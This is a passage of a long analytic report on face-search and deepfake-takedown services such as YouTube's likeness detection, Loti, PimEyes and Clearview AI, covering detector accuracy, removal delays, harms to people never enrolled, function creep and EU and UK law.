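YouTube's help page describes the scan as a search for faces, while its announcement for civic leaders and journalists says the tool looks for a participant's likeness in AI-generated content. Genuine clips still reach the review list, so any filter for AI content must be loose.

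### How well software spots a fake

A deepfake detector is software that estimates whether AI made or altered an image or video. Unlike face search, it looks for traces left by the generating software, regardless of who is in the picture. Detectors do very well on standard research datasets but much worse on material from social media.

In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. All did worse than on their usual test sets, and one detector's accuracy fell from 99% to 69%. Ordinary editing accounts for part of the drop. Four detectors that scored about 99% on clean test videos averaged about 70% after the researchers added watermarks, subtitles, scrolling comments or stickers. Heavy skin smoothing, a common beauty filter, raised one detector's miss rate from 27%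 to 39%.

Detection accuracy also depends on the type of fake. Software that animates a face to match a soundtrack makes it easy to fake a doctor recommending a supplement, and its output was among the hardest to detect. Detectors were 80% accurate on these fakes, compared with 96% on faces from an older kind of image generator. Yang and colleagues also found that detectors trained on their newer and messier collection did better on the social media clips, so some of the weakness comes from outdated training data.

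Commercial tools had similar trouble with political fakes. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated online and that fact-checkers or news organisations had verified. The best commercial tool classified 93.5% of the images correctly, but the best of three tools classified only 77% of the videos correctly. Labelling every video fake would have been correct for about 82%, because 141 of the 173 were fake.

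Two more tests, from July 2026, show how much the results depend on the tool and its settings. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) ran 36 detectors on 100 images chosen to be difficult. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), the detection company BitMind evaluated its own product, partly on 814 videos that had circulated in 2024. The table shows some of the results. The false alarm rates for the political videos follow from the tools' reported accuracy and miss rates.

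| Test | Tool | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyachi and Uys, videos from 2024 | BitMind, default setting | 58% | 14% |
| Miyachi and Uys, videos from 2024 | BitMind, strict setting | 24% | 1% |
| Lin and colleagues, political videos | AI or Not | 83% | 59% |
| Lin and colleagues, political videos | Hive | 34% | 9% |
| Deshmukh and colleagues, difficult images | Neural Defend | 99% | 14% |
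| Deshmukh and colleagues, difficult images | Hive | 30% | 0% |

Neural Defend's 99% is impressive, but the test had only 21 genuine images, three of which the tool wrongly flagged. The political set had only 32 genuine videos, so these false alarm rates are rough estimates.

BitMind's figures may also understate what a frequently updated detector can do. The company ran an April 2026 version of its detector on fakes made that June and July, and it caught 80% of the videos and 92% of the images at the default setting. The fakes came from a contest that BitMind uses to challenge its detector, not from social media. The set included no genuine videos, so the test didn't measure false alarms.

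False alarms matter a great deal in a face search because most matches for a famous person are genuine. Suppose a celebrity's review list has 1,000 videos, of which 50 are fakes. At BitMind's default setting, the detector would flag 29 of the fakes and 131 of the genuine videos, so fewer than one in five flagged videos would be fake. At the strict setting, it would flag about ten genuine videos but only 12 of the 50 fakes.

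Detectors of this quality could put the likeliest fakes at the top of a review list, but they are a poor replacement for the judgement of the person in the video. Using the detector instead of the doctor to identify the fakes among the 450 matched adverts would lower the final figure in the worked example from 192 to 117 at the default setting and to 48 at the strict one.

### What happens to a removal request

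Loti's chief executive told TheWrap in early 2025 that his company removes 95% of offending material within 17 hours. It is unclear what the 95% is a share of. If it covers only the items that Loti found and reported, which seems likely, it corresponds only to the removal rate in the worked example. Raising that rate from 80% to 95% would increase the final figure from 192 to 227.

The average can also hide large differences between types of content. Loti says that platforms usually remove explicit material promptly, but that impostor accounts are far more common and harder to deal with. The company may send as many as 1,000 requests in a day for a single high-profile client. If 95% of them succeeded within 17 hours, about 50 items would still be up, and the next day could bring another thousand requests. So many requests suggest that removal does little to discourage the people who post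 the material, though the requests probably cover many impostor accounts as well as deepfakes.

Loti tells its clients that Russia is "out of bounds" because sites there typically ignore its takedown requests. Elsewhere, it can put pressure on an uncooperative site through companies the site depends on, such as its domain registrar or payment processor, but Russian sites can use domestic alternatives. Loti can still get social media posts that link to the Russian sites taken down, which makes the material harder to find but leaves it online.

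YouTube cooperates, but it doesn't remove everything people report. Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos* listed the factors YouTube said in 2024 that it would weigh. They include whether the video is realistic, whether it identifies a particular person, whether it tells viewers that AI made it, and whether it is parody, satire or otherwise in the public interest. YouTube also considers whether it shows a well-known person committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate.

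The doctor's advert is an easy case under these rules because it is a realistic video of an identifiable person endorsing a product. A sketch that uses a senator's face to mock the senator's voting record would probably stay up. That would hurt the senator, but a tool that let politicians remove satire would be worse. The cases in between are difficult, such as a realistic fake that its maker captions as a joke but that viewers share without the caption.

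Timing is another weakness. YouTube may give the uploader 48 hours to take the video down before it starts a review. YouTube says on its complaint form that it notifies the uploader and lets them edit or remove the video. This is fair to someone who made an honest mistake, but a scammer can use the notice to alter the advert or prepare a new account, much as the people who faked Sholas changed his face when he complained.

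How much the delay matters depends on how fast the video gets its views. If a viral sexual deepfake gets half of its remaining views every six hours, removing it after 17 hours would prevent about 14% of its total views, and removing it after 48 hours would prevent almost none. If a supplement advert gets half of its remaining views every three days, removing it after 17 hours would prevent about 85% of its total views, and removing it after 48 hours would prevent 63%.

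YouTube has said little about how many fakes its tool removes. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, told Axios in March 2026 that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal and that most of what they found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". In a CNBC report archived by the AI Incident Database, he said removals were low largely because many creators choose to leave the videos up. He gave no accuracy figures.

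Hanif's explanation is plausible for the people who had the tool then, mostly professional video makers, for whom a fan's AI clip can be free publicity. Loti's chief executive similarly estimated that half of his clients don't care about harmless fakes. But removals could also be low because the scan misses the worst fakes, or because people have given up asking. Malwarebytes quotes a creator who would look more kindly on the tool if YouTube "actually acted upon these kinds of reports", and several others made the same complaint.

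YouTube could settle this by publishing how many matches the search finds, what share of them clients judge to be fake, how many removals are requested and granted, and how long a video typically stays up before removal. Figures on how often uploaders win disputes over likeness claims would also help. PPC Land noted that YouTube did not disclose them when it announced the dispute system.

### Where the search cannot look

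A web search doesn't cover live calls or private messages, where impersonation can cause very large losses. Deshmukh and colleagues mention a widely reported case in which fraudsters impersonated people on a video call and cost a multinational company tens of millions of dollars.

TheWrap describes a French woman who lost $900,000 over more than a year to scammers posing as Brad Pitt. They used AI-made photographs of the actor in a hospital bed, supposedly with kidney cancer. The search can't reach closed groups either, and these are an obvious place for classmates or colleagues to share a sexual deepfake of someone they all know.

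The search is better suited to public scams. The same article reports that an operation in Tbilisi, Georgia, took $35 million from thousands of people by promoting cryptocurrency schemes with deepfakes and made-up news stories about British celebrities, including the financial journalist Martin Lewis. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) reports that in 2026 scammers impersonated the governor of the Bank of Italy in fake investment videos. Removing such videos could stop the fraud before scammers begin private conversations with victims.

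The people who lose the money can't ask for that search, though, because only Lewis or the governor can enrol. A celebrity who pays for protection also protects strangers, which counts in favour of the search. But viewers get no protection when scammers switch to a trusted face whose owner never enrolled, such as a local doctor's.

Americans reported to the FBI that they lost $632 million in 2025 to investment fraud involving AI. Suppose that half of this began with a public deepfake of a real person, and that a search prevented losses at the same rate as it stopped adverts in the worked example. If everyone impersonated had enrolled, the search would have saved about $60 million, or 7% of all AI-related losses reported to the FBI that year. If one in ten had enrolled, it would have saved about $6 million. Both estimates are probably too high, because some viewers would have seen the adverts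 before the platform removed them.

The loss of dignity is harder to measure. A search can help an adult who appears in a sexual deepfake on a public site, particularly if the site responds to removal requests. It does much less for someone whose fake circulates in a group chat, and nothing for children, who can't enrol with YouTube. Removal is also of limited comfort to a woman whose colleagues have already watched the video.

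### The case for searching anyway

Defenders of the search can accept all of this and still argue that it should be compared with what most victims would otherwise do, which is wait until somebody tells them. Suppose that friends or patients would tip off the doctor about 10% of the fake adverts, and that the later steps of the example stay the same. The doctor would then get rid of about 43 of the 1,000 adverts, compared with 192 with the search. The search would leave about four-fifths of the adverts up, but it would still remove more than four times as many as tip-offs would.

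A victim also can't use their legal rights or a platform's complaint form until they know about the fake. Finding more fakes therefore makes each improvement to the later steps more valuable, which is the strongest point in the search's favour. If platforms removed every reported fake and blocked all reposts, the doctor who relied on tip-offs would still get rid of only 76 adverts, compared with 342 with the search.

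The search can also find fakes sooner. According to AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026*, enrolled creators find fakes within days of upload, while others may hear of them from a viewer weeks later, after several thousand views. AIR works with YouTube creators and gives no data for the claim, but it is what one would expect from a scan of new uploads. If an advert's views have a three-day half-life, removing it after two days prevents 63% of them, and removing it after two weeks prevents 4%. AIR adds that most creators enrol only after the first fake turns up, so many don't get this advantage with that fake.

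Speed matters most for sexual deepfakes, which can spread within hours. In January 2024, pornographic fakes of Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the platform blocked searches for her name. Swift had millions of fans to raise the alarm, but a student or a nurse may be the last person in their circle to find out. An alert on the first day could let them report the original before others copy it, which is much easier than reporting each copy later. For fakes that spread this fast, though, the alert helps only if the site also acts within hours.

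Searching by hand is itself harmful. A woman who suspects that somebody has made sexual deepfakes of her would have to search pornographic sites for her own face, and even if she found nothing, she would have to search again the following week in case new ones had been posted. A service can do this for her and show her only the likely matches. She might still have to look at those herself, unless an agent or a friend could do it for her.

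Loti's chief executive told TheWrap that clients consistently report relief. "The mental space dedicated to this is gone," he said. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and relieved clients may not know what the service has missed. But people probably do feel better when they no longer have to check every day, and that benefit doesn't depend on how many fakes the service removes.

The defenders' case is weaker for people who are unlikely to be impersonated. They gain little from an alert they may never receive, while the service still scans everyone else's face on their behalf. The case is also weaker when a victim already knows about the fake and the platform ignores the report, as TikTok ignored Sholas's.

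## What happens to people who never signed up?

A watchlist scan does nothing more to bystanders if it deletes their templates as promised, whereas a face index lets a stranger with a photograph find out who they are. Either design might also make people less willing to appear or speak in public. There is strong evidence that identification by strangers harms people, but only weak evidence for the other harms. The main worry about a watchlist scan is that its operator could turn it into something more harmful.

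### Measured and deleted, or measured and kept

Suppose YouTube's software measures a woman's face in a friend's holiday video, finds no match and deletes the template. She suffers no tangible harm, and nobody appears to have documented any injury from such scans other than false matches. The objection is that, as a matter of principle, a company should not measure her face without asking or telling her.

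Defenders can reply that YouTube already checks uploads for copied films and songs, and that email providers scan messages for spam. The comparison is fair as long as the service deletes the face templates of people who never signed up. Breaking a promise to delete them would matter much more than keeping a spam filter's data, which has little other use, because a face template can identify the same person in other videos for years.

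A face index puts people at risk as soon as it is built, because thieves, new owners or courts may get hold of the face templates, and people can't change their faces the way they would change a stolen password. Clearview AI, which sells searches of an index built from web pictures, admitted in February 2020 that an intruder had obtained its customer list. Its lawyer said that nobody had reached its servers, according to BuzzFeed News.

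People can ask PimEyes to leave them out of its results, but they first have to know that it exists. In a letter to the company, the US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) complained that the opt-out form requires a government ID, so people must hand over sensitive data to protect their privacy. PimEyes' owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, told the German news site netzpolitik.org that his staff carry out opt-out requests within one working day (*The user is the stalker, not the search engine*). When the interviewer suggested asking people's permission beforehand, he replied: "Should everyone be asked if they can be googled every day?" But unlike a search for someone's name, a face search also finds pages that never mention the name.

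In the same interview, Gobronidze said the database held up to 2.1 billion faces, which is further evidence against his later denial that PimEyes uses face templates.

### Identified by a stranger

In 2020, netzpolitik.org reporters Laufer and Meineck tested PimEyes, then under its previous owners, for *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*. They describe a gay banker in Frankfurt whom they call Dylan. A PimEyes search with his profile picture from a professional networking site found a forgotten snapshot of him at an LGBT boat party eight years earlier. Dylan is out at work but knows many colleagues who are not, and he said, "This search engine can out people."

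The reporters also searched for 94 members of the German parliament, using screenshots from its television channel. Many of the faces were at an angle, and the reporters shrank them to the size of stamps. Their program ran all 94 searches in under five minutes, and PimEyes found other pictures of 93 of the politicians. Politicians are easy targets because the web is full of captioned photographs of them. The search found only two pictures of Dylan, but even one may be enough for someone who wants to know where he spends his evenings.

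Other people have actually used PimEyes on strangers. Michigan Public (2023) reported that TikTok videos with millions of views showed how to identify people with PimEyes and other search tools, including a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes some users hunting suspects in the US Capitol riot and others stalking women. In Planet Woo's *This face recognition search engine is creepily accurate*, one anonymous user admitted to looking up the identities of women in pornography and then searching for explicit pictures of his Facebook friends. Another used PimEyes to identify people who harassed him on Twitter.

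Activists used PimEyes to help name at least 20 officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, some of whom had partly covered their faces. Blackburn called this a threat to the officers and their families, while supporters would call it accountability for officials who hide their identity. The activists broke PimEyes' terms, which forbid searching for other people.

PimEyes did not always discourage people from searching for others. Until journalists began asking questions in 2020, its founders suggested searching for celebrities and ran a second site that invited users to "find out more about your crush". Premium customers could set alerts for 25 different faces. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre later relayed a report that customers could set alerts for up to 500 images or combinations of images, notifying them when a face appeared on a new site. A stalker could use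 such an alert to keep track of somebody without searching again.

Gobronidze conceded in the interview that his company doesn't check whether customers have permission to search for a face. He argued that verifying identity would turn PimEyes into a "data accumulating monster". Yet PimEyes asks people for ID to leave the index but only a photograph to search it. The company monitors for signs such as 1,200 searches in a day or alerts for ten different women, not for missing consent.

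He also said that most of his customers were women, that PimEyes had got more than 10,000 images taken down since the start of 2022, 90% of them revenge porn, and that he knew of no crime committed through the site. The takedowns are a benefit, but the absence of known crimes is much weaker evidence in the site's favour, because a woman who is stalked rarely learns how her stalker found her.

The index can harm the same victims it helps. A man whom Laufer and Meineck call Tom had spent months tracking nude photographs of his wife that somebody had posted without her consent. He tried PimEyes and immediately found 61 results. Anyone else with her photograph could have found them too, and he could not get them all removed. Victims have to find every copy and persuade every site to act, because a stalker needs only one page with a name or workplace on it.

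Sex workers are at particular risk. People used FindFace, an earlier face search tool, to unmask and stalk them, according to POGO, a US watchdog group. 404 Media's *Underground Facial Recognition Tool Unmasks Camgirls* describes a newer site that finds the streaming pages of women who perform on webcam. Users could search with an ordinary photo from a woman's social media, so the site could reveal her work to an employer or relative.

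### People who keep out of sight

A chilling effect is a change people make in their lawful behaviour because they fear surveillance. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, warned of one at a parliamentary hearing on police face searches in September 2026. She said people would have to assume that a database held their faces and voices, and might withdraw from public life for fear of attracting police attention (Koever, 2026, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*). This was an expert's prediction, and nobody appears to have measured such an effect for YouTube's scan or for PimEyes.

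In the best-known measurement of how surveillance changes behaviour, *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US internet surveillance. The finding supports the idea that people give up lawful activities when they learn that somebody may be watching. But it concerns reading about sensitive subjects under government surveillance, so it can't predict how many people would avoid a friend's camera because of a company's face search.

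The evidence on face search so far consists of individual cases. Dylan posts about LGBT rights under an alias and fears that a face search could connect the alias to his job. The man behind the webcam search site told 404 Media that if women minded, "the sad reality is this job is not for you", recommending the withdrawal that Sombetzki fears.

Protesters have more concrete reasons for fear. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that US immigration agents have used an app that searches government databases of more than 1.2 billion face images while detaining protesters. Those images come from government records, so removing every company's web index would not have protected the protesters from that app.

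How much people hold back depends on what they believe a system does, which may differ from what it actually does. Few bystanders have heard of YouTube's scan, so it probably discourages few of them. If YouTube told them about it, as fairness seems to require, more might avoid cameras. Impersonation can also drive people out of public life. A doctor who stops posting health advice after a fake advert impersonates them might return if a search could reliably remove the fakes.

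### What counts as function creep

Function creep is the spread of a system's use beyond its original purpose. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops distinguishes it from ordinary innovation by how the change happens. The system begins to do a different kind of thing, but so quietly or gradually that the change never gets the debate it needs.

By that standard, YouTube's expansion from celebrities to all adults isn't function creep, because the company announced it and the purpose stayed the same. Function creep can occur when a system's operator admits new users, adopts new purposes or adds new data, or when an authority compels the operator to cooperate.

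### Clearview AI's users, purposes and data

At first, Clearview AI set few limits on who could use its service. When the company developed it in 2017, its founders did not know who would pay for it, so they courted property firms, banks and retailers. The Irish Times' *Clearview*, a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes how investors and friends also got logins. In October 2018 the grocery billionaire John Catsimatidis asked a waiter to photograph his daughter's date. Within seconds the app identified the man as a venture capitalist from San Francisco. Catsimatidis later tried the technology in one of his shops, where people had been stealing ice cream.

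In February 2020 Clearview's chief executive said on television that the tool was "strictly for law enforcement". According to internal documents obtained by BuzzFeed News, people at 2,228 organisations, including more than 200 companies, had run nearly 500,000 searches. Most of Clearview's clients were using free trials. New York police officers had run more than 11,000 searches although their department had no contract. Officers in Raleigh, North Carolina, kept using the app after their department banned it.

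Clearview now sells to police, government agencies and public defenders rather than the public, according to GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet*. Its customer base narrowed after a year in which press investigations, lawsuits and angry letters from technology companies exposed how widely it had given out access. Outside pressure can evidently reverse this kind of spread, but Clearview faced that pressure only after years of private use.

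Government agencies have widened their use of Clearview. In 2020 ICE told BuzzFeed News that it mainly used the tool to investigate child exploitation and other cybercrime, though its deportation officers had occasionally used it too. By September 2025 the agency had signed a $9.2 million contract for "a broad range of investigations", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Biometric Update reports that US border officers have built Clearview into what they call tactical targeting. The army wants it to help special forces identify high-value targets, and NASA has also bought access.

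Local police may follow the same path. Dallas police have considered extending their Clearview searches to trespassing and package theft, according to the related news in Biometric Update's *Complaint filed against PimEyes in UK*. Most people would accept a face search to find an abused child. But once a police force has paid for the tool and trained its officers, searching for a parcel thief costs almost nothing extra, so somebody has to forbid such searches to prevent them.

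Clearview claimed to have more than 3 billion images in early 2020. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported more than 10 billion the following year and 20 billion in March 2022. The figure is more than 50 billion in the ICE contract and now more than 70 billion in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*. Someone the search could not find in 2020 may be easy to find today, even if they have posted nothing, because friends, employers and event photographers post pictures of them.

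Clearview is also testing InquiryIQ, an AI assistant that starts from a face match and looks for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, according to Gulf News' *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. Clearview says it is a prototype, no police force has it yet and a human would have to verify the results. If the face match is wrong, the assistant could assemble a detailed and convincing file on the wrong person.

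### German police and a private index

Germany's government wants to let federal police and the migration office run face searches of publicly accessible images online, including social media. Police would look for suspects, and the migration office would identify asylum seekers. A similar plan failed in 2024, partly because of resistance in the chamber that represents the states. The new bills reached parliament in July 2026, and by then opponents had gathered more than 167,000 signatures (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*).

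The government says the bills would not create a permanent database or allow live surveillance of public webcams. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig argues that police may already make such searches by hand and that software would only speed them up (Biometric Update, *German gov't retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*). A police union official told the September hearing that officers could use the power only in specific cases and under set conditions.

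Hubig's argument leaves out the protection that slow manual searches give. An officer who has to scroll through pictures by hand will do it for a murder suspect but not for everybody at a demonstration. With software, two reporters needed less than five minutes for 94 faces. Conditions on each search could replace some of the lost protection, but Markus Löffelmann, a law professor who testified at the hearing, considered the bills' conditions inadequate.

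The promise to create no database is also hard to keep. Parliament's research service and an expert opinion written for AlgorithmWatch both concluded that police could not run these searches without one. At the hearing, Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, suggested that police could use an outside provider such as PimEyes. They would then not have to collect and store the pictures themselves, which she said EU law forbids. Koever points out that the provider's own collection breaks the same law.

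If the bills pass in this form, state investigators could start using PimEyes's index, which is sold to the public for finding their own pictures, without any change to the company's software. This would be function creep with both a new user and a new purpose, although the parliamentary debate makes it much more public than most. The outcome was still open near the end of September. Almost all the experts at the hearing except the police representatives wanted changes, and some wanted parliament to drop the plans entirely.

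These are powers to search rather than orders to a company. Authorities have had little need to compel Clearview or PimEyes, since both have worked with police willingly. PimEyes told the BBC that it was helping police in four countries, including Germany, to combat human trafficking, crimes against children and terrorism. Compulsion matters more for companies that would refuse to cooperate. A court could use a warrant or subpoena to make Loti hand over data, including its customers' templates. If Loti also keeps an index of strangers, a court might be able to demand that too. A company that has deleted its templates cannot hand them over.

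### Could YouTube's scan identify anyone else?

YouTube's assurance that its tool can identify only enrolled people depends on what the gallery contains, and YouTube controls that.

YouTube could search for someone who never enrolled just by adding that person's template, which it could compute from a passport photograph or a video still. The software would compare the template with new faces exactly as it does for enrolled people. If police supplied a list of 10,000 suspects, the same scan could report new uploads showing any of them, probably including private family videos. YouTube would not need to keep any bystanders' templates to do this.

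The ID check and selfie video required for enrolment would not stop this, because YouTube imposes them on applicants and its engineers could presumably bypass them. The size of the list would not stop it either, since 10,000 templates would fit in about 20 megabytes.

Turning the scan into a face index would be a bigger change, but still affordable. If YouTube kept templates of 100 million faces a day, they would fill about 75 terabytes a year, which is very little for a company that already stores the videos. To make older uploads searchable, YouTube would also have to process them, which would be expensive but would need no new technology.

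Contracts protect enrolled people better than bystanders. Enrolled people have agreed to terms that say how YouTube will use their data, but a bystander in somebody else's video may have no agreement with YouTube about the scan, and so relies on the company's public promises. Regulators can punish companies that break such promises. Some places also require consent before a company may process biometric data, and those laws are probably the strongest protection.

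A government could order YouTube to add the face of someone who never signed up to its gallery. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after it found another way in, so the case did not settle how far such orders can go. YouTube would find it harder than Apple did to argue that the demand was too burdensome, because adding a face to an existing gallery would take much less work than writing that software.

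YouTube also has commercial reasons not to search for strangers on behalf of police. When PimEyes results turned out to include YouTube content in 2020, YouTube said it would send PimEyes a cease-and-desist letter. Running such searches itself would be an embarrassing reversal and might drive away uploaders.

Commercial pressure could change the tool sooner than police pressure would. YouTube told Axios that it was considering letting people earn money from videos that use their likeness, as rights holders already can when someone reuses their music or film. A removal tool needs to find harmful fakes, but if enrolled people earned money from every match, including harmless ones, they would want a lower matching threshold, a search of old videos and lasting records of who appeared where. A false match could then send a bystander's advertising income to a stranger.

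For these reasons, the watchlist scan is safer than an index, though how much safer depends on the operator. Clearview could extend its reach by issuing another login. YouTube would have to alter its system, break a public promise and risk legal action to extend its own. But outsiders might not notice the change, and the public learned how widely Clearview had spread only through journalists and leaked documents.

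### The argument that faces are already exposed

Defenders of face search can argue that generative AI has already made every public photograph exploitable. Anyone can turn a few pictures into a fake, so refusing to search protects nobody and only keeps victims from finding out. Gobronidze makes the related argument that copies would replace his own product, PimEyes, if it closed.

The argument is persuasive for a watchlist scan that deletes its data. Abolishing YouTube's scan would give bystanders some privacy in principle and protection against future misuse, both of which have value. But it would not make their faces any harder to fake, and it would take alerts away from people whom scammers are impersonating.

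Face search creates a risk that image generators don't, because making a fake and identifying a stranger are different abilities. An image generator can put a woman's face into a pornographic scene, but it doesn't reveal her name or where she works. PimEyes, a face search engine, may lead to both if her picture is on her employer's website. The privacy of people who never signed up depends on others being unable to search for them by face, not on protection from image generators.

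Generative AI makes an index more dangerous. Someone who sees a sexual deepfake of a woman they don't know could search for her face and identify her. A scammer could use the same search to collect more pictures of a doctor from different angles to make a better fake.

Gobronidze is right that copies appear. PimEyes' founders have since built another face search engine, Public Mirror. But his own account suggests that obstacles still matter. He said PimEyes lost customers and became less attractive to "some type of audience" after it put its results behind a paywall and stopped including social media. If those changes deterred some of that audience, removing the search from open sale would presumably deter more.

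## Is it lawful?

European law forbids face indexes such as PimEyes, but regulators have not managed to stop the company. A watchlist scan that deletes unmatched faces probably falls outside the EU's ban on scraping faces. However, European privacy regulators have published advice under which such a scan would be unlawful without the consent of everyone whose face it measures, and no court appears to have tested that advice in a case about YouTube's tool. In the United States, legality depends mostly on the state. The main laws against deepfakes require platforms to respond to complaints, but not to search for anybody's face.

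### The EU's ban on scraping faces

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV. Scraping means copying material from websites automatically. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

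According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), scraping is untargeted if it gathers faces indiscriminately and targeted if the software looks only for particular people. The guidelines define a database as any collection, even a temporary one, organised so that a computer can search it quickly. These definitions don't bind the courts, which could read the Act differently.

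PimEyes fits the ban closely. The Commission's example of a banned practice is a company that scrapes faces from social media, turns them into numerical templates and compares them with any photograph a user uploads. PimEyes denies that it stores templates, but that would be a poor defence, because the Commission considers it enough that a database can be used for face recognition.

PimEyes has two other possible defences. The ban does not cover a database that existed before February 2025 and has not grown since through AI scraping, but PimEyes keeps scanning the web. The ban also does not cover targeted scraping, which the Commission says includes a tool that receives a person's picture and then searches the internet for that face. PimEyes doesn't qualify because it searches an index of faces that it collected beforehand. The live video search that the company promised in 2025 might qualify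 if it really kept no index. That tool would then be lawful, even though a stalker could use it to do what the ban was meant to prevent.

YouTube's scan probably falls outside the ban. Its gallery holds the faces of people who enrolled, not faces scraped from the web. YouTube promises to delete bystanders' templates, so nobody could search for them later. It also examines files that users uploaded, which is arguably not scraping. The word "temporary" leaves some doubt, though, because if YouTube held a day's templates in a searchable store before comparing them, that store might count as a database even if YouTube emptied it every night.

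Loti is a harder case because it collects material from other people's sites. Its customers are a defined group, which suggests targeted scraping, but its software has to examine about 100 million files a day to find them. Loti has a good argument that it collects only its customers' pictures if it discards every other face, but if it keeps strangers' face templates, it has probably built the kind of database the Act forbids. The Commission says that adding targeted searches to untargeted scraping does not make the untargeted part lawful.

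The ban covers only faces. The Commission says scraping voice samples falls outside it, so a company could build a voice version of PimEyes without breaking Article 5(1)(e). The company would still have to comply with EU privacy law, which also treats voice templates as biometric data.

Police get no exemption from the ban. However, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act forbids building or expanding a database this way but does not seem to forbid police from using an existing one. It is also unclear whether European police may use a database built outside the EU. Germany's plan to let police search the web for faces, perhaps through a provider such as PimEyes, could bring both questions to court.

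### Is a deleted scan still biometric processing?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and Britain kept a close copy after leaving the EU. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data. One ground is consent. Another, "legitimate interests", lets an organisation use data without consent if it has a good reason, needs the data for that reason and does not override people's rights.

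Article 9 also prohibits organisations from processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests is not on the list.

YouTube says on its help page that it relies on consent for enrolled people and on legitimate interests for "the other processing", which includes bystanders. Legitimate interests can cover bystanders only if their templates fall outside Article 9. YouTube presumably relies on its point that the tool can identify only enrolled people.

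The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has considered a very similar system. A summary of its guidelines on video surveillance (EDPB, 2026) describes a hotel whose cameras alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed to be in the database, but the EDPB says the hotel also needs the consent of every other guest the cameras monitor before capturing their biometric data.

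The legal site datenrecht.ch notes that this applies even to guests whom the hotel can't identify because it has no template of them. The VIPs correspond to enrolled people and the other guests to bystanders, and both systems measure every face to find a few people. This makes YouTube's argument hard to sustain.

YouTube could reply that the guidelines also leave some systems outside Article 9. *Video surveillance under GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, gives the example of software that tells categories of people apart without identifying anyone. The comparison is weak, because YouTube sorts faces into "enrolled" and "not enrolled" in order to put a name to the enrolled ones.

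A better reply is that YouTube's purpose is more serious than the hotel's, because finding a sexual deepfake protects somebody's rights and recognising a VIP is only a courtesy. This would count in YouTube's favour when weighing legitimate interests, but Article 9 has no general exception for good causes. It does let EU or national legislators permit such processing for reasons of substantial public interest. A law authorising deepfake scans on condition that platforms delete unmatched faces would make YouTube's legal position much stronger, but no EU country appears to have passed one.

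Asking for consent is not a realistic alternative, because YouTube, unlike a hotel that can ask its guests at reception, has no contact with most people in the background of its users' videos. If the EDPB's reading is right, YouTube would have to stop scanning any European upload that shows somebody who hasn't agreed.

### The man who was not on the watchlist

British judges have already ruled on whether the law applies to measuring a face and then deleting the result. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's face recognition cameras in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018. *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2022), an official summary, records that he was not on the police watchlist and that the system may have deleted his image almost immediately.

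The High Court held in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019) that the police were processing sensitive data about everyone their system scanned, because it had to measure every face to find people on the watchlist. The police had accepted this for those people but denied it for passers-by. The court also held that the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights applied from the moment of capture, however quickly the police deleted the data.

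In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, because they had no clear rules on where to use the cameras or whom to put on the watchlist. They had also failed to take reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias. But the New Law Journal reports that the court found the interference with privacy proportionate, because the effect on Bridges was minor and the potential benefits were great.

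The case undermines YouTube's claim that it performs face recognition only on people who enrol, although it gives some support to a well-run watchlist scan. YouTube's rules on who may join the gallery are much clearer than the police's were, because applicants must be adults and prove the face is theirs. But the police could rely on a law that allows sensitive processing when it is strictly necessary for law enforcement. YouTube has no such law to rely on, so even a proportionate scan could be unlawful under Article 9.

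Regulators would therefore have the stronger argument if they challenged the scan in Europe, but none appears to have done so. YouTube evidently expects to run the scan there, given its agreement with France Télévisions.

### Fines against Clearview

The European decisions against Clearview AI show that regulators clearly object to a face index but can do little about one abroad. PPC Land lists fines of €20 million from Italy and €20 million from Greece in 2022, and €30.5 million from the Netherlands in 2024. In 2022 France also fined the company €20 million, bringing the EU total to €90.5 million. Several of these regulators found that Clearview had no legal ground for processing people's faces and had failed to respect their rights to see and delete their data. Italy also ordered it to erase its data on people in the country.

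The fines have been hard to collect. Clearview refused to pay the French one, according to Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023), and in May 2023 the French regulator found that it was still in breach. No European regulator appears to have announced that Clearview has paid. The company has little reason to pay if it has no European office or bank account to seize.

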